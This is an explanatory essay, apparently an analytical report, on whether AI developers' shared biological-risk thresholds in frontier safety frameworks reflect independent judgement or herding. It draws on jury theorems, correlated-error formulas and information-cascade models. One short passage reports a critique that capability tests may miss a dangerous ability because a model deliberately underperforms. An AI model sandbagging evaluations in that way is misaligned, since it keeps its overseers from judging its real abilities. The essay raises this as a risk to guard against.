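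They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments, since many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute later found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause. Some of this weakening came before Anthropic's February revision, so the revision can't explain all of it. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour, and Google DeepMind softened several commitments that September.

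An older change by Anthropic is more likely to have been imitated. Its first policy allowed it to loosen restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a comparable clause six months later, and Google DeepMind had one by June 2025. Anthropic's example could have made such clauses easier to defend. But all three companies faced the same competition, and OpenAI attached its own conditions.

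Anthropic's later revisions to its AI research threshold fit separate reasoning much better. After readers noticed an ambiguity, version 3.1 specified that a doubling meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 addressed a case that did not arise under any rival's framework, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants the threshold to detect progress that is likely to keep accelerating.

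Anthropic has now also promised to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. The promise covers safeguards, not thresholds, and applies only when the rival is stricter. If companies keep such promises, their safeguards should become more alike even while their thresholds diverge.

### Three biological determinations in 2025

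In 2025 three companies decided within about ten weeks that a new model may have reached their biological threshold. Anthropic decided this about Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI about ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at the start of August. METR describes all three decisions as precautionary.

The three companies reached the same conclusion despite differences in their evidence and definitions. Anthropic had the most direct evidence about novices, from its small uplift trials with Opus 4. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and later said much the same of GPT-5. The companies' definitions differed in their baselines and in who they assumed would be getting help.

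Part of the explanation is that the leading companies were releasing models of similar ability, and each made its decision when it had a new model to release. Release schedules alone could have determined who went first.

Similar tests could also explain why all three said "may have", since a saturated test can neither rule out danger nor establish it. OpenAI and Anthropic used some of the same biology tests, so they were likely to become unable to rule out danger at about the same time.

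By mid-April 2025, before Anthropic's decision, OpenAI had written that models like its deep research tool were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, according to METR. That decision therefore can't explain OpenAI's forecast.

Test scores don't fully explain OpenAI's timing. Its o3 model outscored most virologists on a troubleshooting test that spring, yet OpenAI did not treat o3 as having reached the High threshold. It did treat ChatGPT Agent that way three months later, after Anthropic had taken a similar step. OpenAI had a good reason to be more careful with ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks by itself. Anthropic's decision may also have made OpenAI's easier. Stricter safeguards cost money and can annoy customers, so a company has less to lose by adopting them once a rival has done the same. Releasing an equally capable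 model without them also becomes harder to justify.

Anthropic had also made its own decision easier to carry out. On 14 May, shortly before releasing Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard that the model would trigger. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the model. Google DeepMind added measures against insider threats in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the update. If it had been copying Anthropic's safeguards, it would probably have left insiders out as well.

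Similar models and tests therefore probably explain most of the run of announcements. Anthropic's example could have shifted the timing of its rivals' announcements by weeks or months, but there is little sign that it changed what they believed about their models. Amazon, for example, ran its own trial in 2026 rather than simply following the others, and found no material uplift in biology.

### A tier defined by other companies' decisions

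METR added the three decisions to its example framework on 13 August 2025, about two weeks after the last of them. A developer that adopts the framework presumes that its model has reached the biological tier if it performs about as well as those three models on "biological risk proxy benchmarks". Later evidence, such as a laboratory study of uplift, can overturn this presumption.

Comparing benchmark scores is easier for a small company because it doesn't require recruiting novices or hiring biologists. Outsiders can also check a score comparison more easily than a phrase like "significantly increases the likelihood of success", which METR's tier also contains.

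The three developers had decided only that their models *may* have reached a threshold, and chose to be cautious because they were uncertain. A company that adopts METR's tier, however, uses that uncertain judgment to define the tier, so its own model reaches it simply by resembling theirs.

The table shows what would happen if the three models all scored 40 on a biology benchmark and 40 were the wrong starting point for the tier.

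| Where models actually become dangerous | Models affected by the mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 60 | Those scoring from 40 to 59 | Companies restrict models that are not dangerous |
| A score of 30 | Those scoring from 30 to 39 | Companies release dangerous models without the tier's safeguards |

Restricting a harmless model could be expensive. METR's tier requires identity checks for users who want advanced chemical or biological help, strong security against theft, and filters that withstand thousands of hours of attempts to defeat them. It also rules out publishing the model's weights, so a company that usually releases open models couldn't do so with this one.

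If every developer adopted the clause, the mistake would also become harder to notice. A regulator comparing their frameworks would find them all in agreement, but that agreement would rest on three decisions from the summer of 2025. Those decisions were not fully independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic had tests in common. Economists have modelled in detail how much weight a later company should give to such a series of decisions.

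METR allowed for correction, and the kind of study it had in mind appeared in February 2026. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks. A company might argue that this "indicates otherwise" and leave the tier. But the models' plausible effect on success at a typical task ranged from a modest reduction to more than a doubling, so another company could conclude from the same trial that it had no reason to leave. METR didn't specify how strong the contrary evidence must be. In practice the presumption would probably stand, because overturning it would take a larger and more expensive trial. That is defensible for a danger this severe, provided somebody funds the trial.

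The clause also gives no scores. The three models probably performed differently, so a lenient company could compare its model with the best of them and a strict company with the worst. METR could make the clause easier to correct by listing the tests and results behind each decision. If a later study discredited one of those tests, companies could set aside the decision that depended on it and keep the others.

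## Telling independent agreement from herding

A regulator who finds that eight developers share the non-expert uplift threshold might reason like this:

1. Many developers chose this threshold.
2. Each of them judged competently.
3. They judged separately.
4. So the threshold is probably right.

People reason this way when they ask for a second medical opinion. This is often sensible, but a second opinion adds little if the second doctor only repeats the first doctor's conclusion. The regulator's argument has a similar weakness, because it is doubtful that the developers judged independently.

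Many developers chose the same general idea for the threshold, but the details differ. Their agreement therefore supports, at most, the view that help to non-experts matters, and it can't show how much help is too much. The size of the majority also depends on which developers are counted: eight of the nine with capability thresholds, eight of the twelve with frameworks, or eight of the twenty that signed the Seoul commitments.

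### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the argument a precise form in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The members are independent, so learning that one is right tells you nothing about the others. As the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains this by comparing the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

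For developers, the question might be whether a threshold is low enough to require safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. The table shows how often a majority would answer correctly if the developers were independent of each other.

| Chance that one developer is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

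The bottom row is why competence matters. If each developer is more likely to be wrong than right, adding developers makes the majority worse.

It is hard to say which row describes AI developers, because the largest ones employ biologists and test their models extensively, while some smaller ones may have nobody who could judge the question. Even specialists can make the same mistake, as when the experts and superforecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues expected far more novices to succeed than did. That mistake would lead to a more cautious threshold, but next time specialists could be too optimistic about safety.

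### Shared evidence without contact

Developers might not reach their thresholds independently even if they had never read each other's frameworks. A secret ballot keeps jurors from influencing each other's votes, but they can still all believe the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the common causes that make people right or wrong together. Developers share many of these, including the Virology Capabilities Test and a short list of uplift studies.

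Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence available to all developers points the right way five times out of six. When it does, each developer has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. When the evidence is misleading, each has only a 20% chance. Overall, a developer is right 70% of the time:

5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7

If eleven fully independent developers were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right 92% of the time. With the shared evidence, the figure falls to about 83%. Adding more developers barely helps. Even with a thousand, the majority would almost always be wrong when the evidence was misleading, so the figure cannot exceed five in six, or 83.3%.

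Condorcet's theorem assumes that each developer is more likely to be right than wrong (competence) and that their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes may well be independent once we hold fixed the studies they read. But sometimes those studies will be misleading, and then most developers will probably be wrong, which violates the competence assumption. The philosopher Franz Dietrich (2008) argued that this difficulty is general, because no way of interpreting the probabilities justifies both assumptions at once.

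Discussion between developers gives each company more evidence and more chances to notice a mistake, so each company's judgement may improve. It also leaves the companies relying on more of the same material. After a Frontier Model Forum meeting, a regulator could therefore find that the companies' thresholds are better but that their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### How much correlated judgements are worth

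A formula shows roughly how quickly dependence reduces the value of agreement. Suppose *n* developers each estimate the same quantity, such as how much a model raises a novice's chance of success. Each developer's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The errors are unrelated when *r* is 0 and identical when *r* is 1.

The average of their estimates then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* separate estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of separate estimates that the group is worth:

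*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation *r* | Worth of 8 judgements | Worth of 12 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, twelve developers' judgements are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and another twelve would add less than a tenth of an independent judgement. The limit for any number of developers is 1/*r*, which is two in this case. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a more general model and likewise found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

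Nobody has measured *r* for safety frameworks, and it can't be measured by comparing their texts. *r* is the correlation between developers' errors, and two developers may have written similar thresholds because both were right. Measuring their errors would require knowing the right threshold, and anyone who knew it wouldn't need to count how many developers agree.

Researchers could still measure a related correlation by having safety staff at several companies privately forecast the result of the next laboratory trial, then comparing their errors once the result was known. If everyone was wrong in the same direction by a similar amount, their agreement on thresholds might not be independent either.

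Using the same *r* for every pair of companies is also a simplification. Microsoft's wording ties its threshold closely to OpenAI's, while Magic's threshold has no such link to another company's, so the correlation is probably higher between Microsoft and OpenAI than between Magic and either of them.

### Overconfidence as a possible shared error

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, April 2025) criticises the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and gives an example of what a shared error might look like. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, in a series that presents the writers' own views rather than the institute's.

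Collman and colleagues mainly criticize developers for listing the dangers they can foresee and guarding against those, without estimating the total risk, which includes dangers nobody has thought of. None of the five frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after applying safeguards, or set up a process for estimating probabilities. By contrast, they say, NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

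They also argue that developers make too little allowance for tests that miss a dangerous ability, for instance because the model deliberately underperforms.

One of their objections applies directly to biology. Google DeepMind described its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Collman and colleagues reply that there may be no single minimal set. A model might enable someone to engineer a pathogen because it knows a lot about practical laboratory work, can learn whatever skill it needs, or is good at long-term planning and delegation. If every developer tested mainly for laboratory knowledge, they could all miss a model that was dangerous for one of the other reasons.

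Collman and colleagues suspect that companies omit an estimate of the total risk partly because of commercial pressure, since an honest estimate might scare off investors and lead policymakers to intervene. If so, every company could make the same omission without copying the others.

Parts of this criticism are out of date. It covers the December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI replaced that same month. Developers also do not appear to trust tests blindly. OpenAI now treats the ability it elicits from a model as a lower bound, and in 2025 three developers added safeguards because they could not rule out danger.

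The criticism about missing numbers has held up better. None of the eight non-expert thresholds specifies an acceptable level of risk, and Stelling and colleagues later scored all twelve frameworks very low on looking for unknown risks. Collman and colleagues consider disasters on the scale of human extinction very likely. Many people dispute that, but they can still want an estimate of how often tests miss something. If Collman and colleagues are right about the omission, a developer couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its rivals' frameworks look the same.

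### How a cascade forms

Developers who all think for themselves can still make the same errors. Herding is worse in one respect, because later developers may stop adding their own judgement. Economists call an extreme form of this an information cascade, in which people make the same choice whatever their own evidence suggests. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) separately showed that this can happen even when everyone is perfectly rational.

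Suppose developers choose in turn between two thresholds, each equally likely to be the better one. Every developer has private evidence, which favours the better threshold 70% of the time. Each can see earlier developers' choices but not their evidence. If the evidence is evenly balanced overall, a developer follows its own.

- Developer A has only its own evidence and follows it.
- Developer B can infer A's evidence from A's choice. If B's evidence agrees, B makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, and B follows its own evidence.
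- Developer C sees both choices. If A and B chose differently, their evidence cancels out and C is in the position that A was in. If they chose the same threshold, C knows that two pieces of evidence favour it. C's own evidence can't outweigh two pieces, so C chooses that threshold regardless.
- Developer D can learn nothing from C's choice, because C would have made it anyway. D therefore faces the same situation as C and makes the same choice, as does everyone after D.

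A and B are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the remaining 42% of cases they differ, and the process starts again with the next two developers. The chance that the cascade eventually settles on the worse threshold is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

The result depends on what a developer does when the evidence is balanced. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, it tosses a coin, so B sometimes copies A despite having contrary evidence, and C can't tell when this has happened. The table compares the results.

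| How developers decide | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One developer uses only its own evidence | 30% |
| Cascade, with a coin toss when the evidence is balanced | 24.7% |
| Cascade, with each developer following its own evidence when balanced | 15.5% |
| Majority vote of eleven developers who judge separately | 7.8% |

Following is rational because later developers in a cascade do better than they would alone. But even under the more favourable rule, they are wrong about twice as often as a majority of eleven separate judges. A developer that follows doesn't reveal its own evidence, so those who choose later have less to go on. A long line of matching thresholds may therefore give a regulator little more evidence than the first two judgements.

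A slightly better-informed leader can make things worse. If A is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, B should trust A over its own evidence. Everyone then follows A, and they are all wrong 29% of the time, compared with 15.5% in the ordinary cascade. A would have to be right about 84.5% of the time for following it immediately to work as well. This matters for AI because the companies with the most biologists also tended to publish early.

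### Whether the model fits AI developers

The order of publication is consistent with a cascade. Anthropic's first policy did not single out novices, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic later did, one after another. On a simple reading of the model, Anthropic's choice cancels one of those three, leaving two in favour of the non-expert threshold. That would have been enough for Anthropic to adopt it in October 2024 regardless of its own evidence, and for Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft to follow in February 2025. However, the same dates fit several other explanations, and real developers had more information than each other's choices. xAI also did not adopt the threshold in February 2025, as a developer in a cascade would have done.

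Cascades depend on people choosing between a few distinct options. If developers could choose from a continuous range, and small differences in their evidence led to small differences in their choices, others could infer each developer's evidence from its choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews this result and some exceptions.

A threshold set at a "significant" increase in a novice's chance of success reveals almost nothing about the company's reasoning, because the word could mean a doubling or a tenfold increase. A specific figure, such as a 3.2-fold increase, would reveal something. Publishing numbers, or the reasons behind them, would make it harder for a cascade to form.

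Cascades are also fragile. In the example, everyone knows that the cascade rests on only two pieces of evidence, so one new public piece may be enough to make the next developer take its own evidence into account. Agreement maintained by penalties or shared interests is much more stable, and usually grows more stable as more people join.

If the non-expert threshold were purely a cascade, a clear public result showing that novices were the wrong people to worry about should quickly change some developers' minds. If none did change their minds, they might have good private evidence for the threshold, or they might be reluctant to differ from their rivals for commercial reasons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too imprecise to provide such a result.

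### When it makes sense to follow someone else

A small developer might reasonably object that following a better-informed company isn't a failure of judgement. Most people accept a weather forecast without studying the atmosphere. The philosopher Adam Elga uses forecasts as his example of complete deference in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). If his local forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, he adopts the same probability.

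Suppose a leading developer has an 80% chance of setting a good threshold, and six small developers each have a 60% chance. A small developer that copies the leader raises its own chance to 80%. Copying also loses little accuracy overall. The leader knows so much more than the others that even the best way of combining all seven separate judgements would be right only about 81% of the time.

The loss from copying is larger when the developers are equally well informed. If each of seven developers judged independently and was right 70% of the time, a majority would be right about 87% of the time. If they all copied one developer, that figure would fall to 70%. Deference therefore makes more sense for a start-up without biologists than for a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft.

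Even when copying is wise, an outsider shouldn't count the copy as independent support. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that the guru has a thousand followers gives an outsider no further reason to trust him.

Following someone doesn't always mean adding nothing, though. Suppose a second developer starts from the leader's threshold and checks it. It accepts every good threshold but catches half of the bad ones. If the leader is right 80% of the time, the second developer's agreement raises the chance that the threshold is good to about 89%:

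0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

If it had checked nothing, the figure would have stayed at 80%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues against Goldman that agreement does not always have to be independent to count as evidence.

The philosopher Zach Barnett suggests asking whether one should have expected the agreement. If two people, or twenty, were certain to agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's. Someone who had read the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic could probably have guessed that Amazon's would mention non-experts. Amazon's agreement on that point should therefore count for less than if it had been unexpected.

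### Thresholds as choices about acceptable risk

Even if the developers had judged separately and well, their agreement might not show that their thresholds are right, because there might be no right answer. The Seoul commitments describe thresholds as the point where severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless a company adequately reduced them, and how much risk is tolerable is partly a question of values.

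The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this objection to jury theorems in politics. The theorems need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote. The standard could be a moral fact, if such facts exist, or a view that a society had already settled on. Often the more practical difficulty is that nobody has specified the question voters are supposed to answer.

A threshold for biological weapons raises two separate questions. The first is how much a model with this level of ability would increase the expected harm from attacks, which has an answer even if we can't currently measure it. The second is how much additional harm society should accept in exchange for what the model offers, which depends on how people weigh benefits against dangers. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm as the common unit for comparing misuse thresholds, which would let companies argue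 about the facts without first agreeing on what is acceptable.

When companies answer both questions at once, matching thresholds can hide large disagreements. Suppose one developer believes that models at a certain level would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, and refuses to accept more than that. Another believes the same models would add 1 percentage point, and is willing to accept up to that much. Both would set their threshold at that level, although they disagree tenfold about both the danger and how much of it is acceptable.

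If the public, developers and governments all agreed on an acceptable limit, that would be a good reason to adopt it, even if no limit were objectively correct. But the eight developers belong to only one of these groups. They earn money from releasing models, while most of the people an attack would harm have no say in the threshold. The regulator's argument is therefore strongest for factual claims, such as whether a model helps a novice past a particular obstacle, and much weaker for the choice of threshold.

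### Practical tests of independence

A regulator can't observe how developers think, but it can ask for evidence about how they reached their thresholds. Four kinds seem most useful.

Before reading what other companies have written, each developer could record its proposed threshold, its reasons and its confidence. The developers could then exchange and discuss their records, keeping the originals as evidence of what each thought beforehand. Some courts have used a similar method to limit the influence of senior members. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some US Navy courts still do something similar.

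A regulator could ask several developers for sealed threshold proposals and open them on the same day. It is too late to do this properly for the non-expert threshold, because everyone in the field knows about it, but it would work better for newer risks, such as rogue deployments of AI agents. Not every developer would need to take part. *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior* (Wolitzky, 2022) shows that if even one person in a hundred decides without seeing the others' choices, and everyone knows which people did so, the rest can eventually learn the truth from them. There are far too few AI developers for one in a hundred to help, but two or three independent proposals could still be better evidence than eight that might have been copied.

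Agreement between two teams on a threshold is more informative if they derived it from different evidence. One team might start with the stages where novices fail in the laboratory, and the other with records of past attacks and the harm they caused. If both arrived at roughly a threefold increase in a novice's chance of success, a mistake in the laboratory data alone would be unlikely to explain the agreement. Two teams that put the same benchmark scores into the same formula would agree even if the scores were wrong. Teams at the same company could also derive thresholds separately, though they would share its commercial interests.

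Developers could disclose the studies, tests, advisers and earlier frameworks that influenced each threshold, and say what they would have chosen without each one. If five of eight developers had relied mainly on the same adviser, a regulator could treat those five thresholds as little more than one judgement, without having to estimate how correlated they were. However, companies may leave out a rival's framework or forget where an idea came from. Outside advisers could publish their client lists to make omissions easier to spot.

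A developer with its own reasons for a threshold should be able to name a finding that would lead it to move that threshold, such as a large trial in which novices gained nothing from using a model. If it would move its threshold only if Anthropic or OpenAI revised theirs, its agreement with them adds no evidence that the threshold is right.

Real revisions sometimes show whether developers decide independently. When OpenAI dropped persuasion and Anthropic dropped cyberattacks, their main rivals didn't follow, so those rivals were evidently making some decisions for themselves. The evidence of independence is weaker for the non-expert threshold. OpenAI kept its focus on novices after Google DeepMind stopped referring to non-experts, so it probably wasn't copying Google DeepMind. But that doesn't show what the smaller developers would do if OpenAI changed its own threshold. A regulator could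 ask them now and, if OpenAI later makes such a change, compare their answers with what they did.
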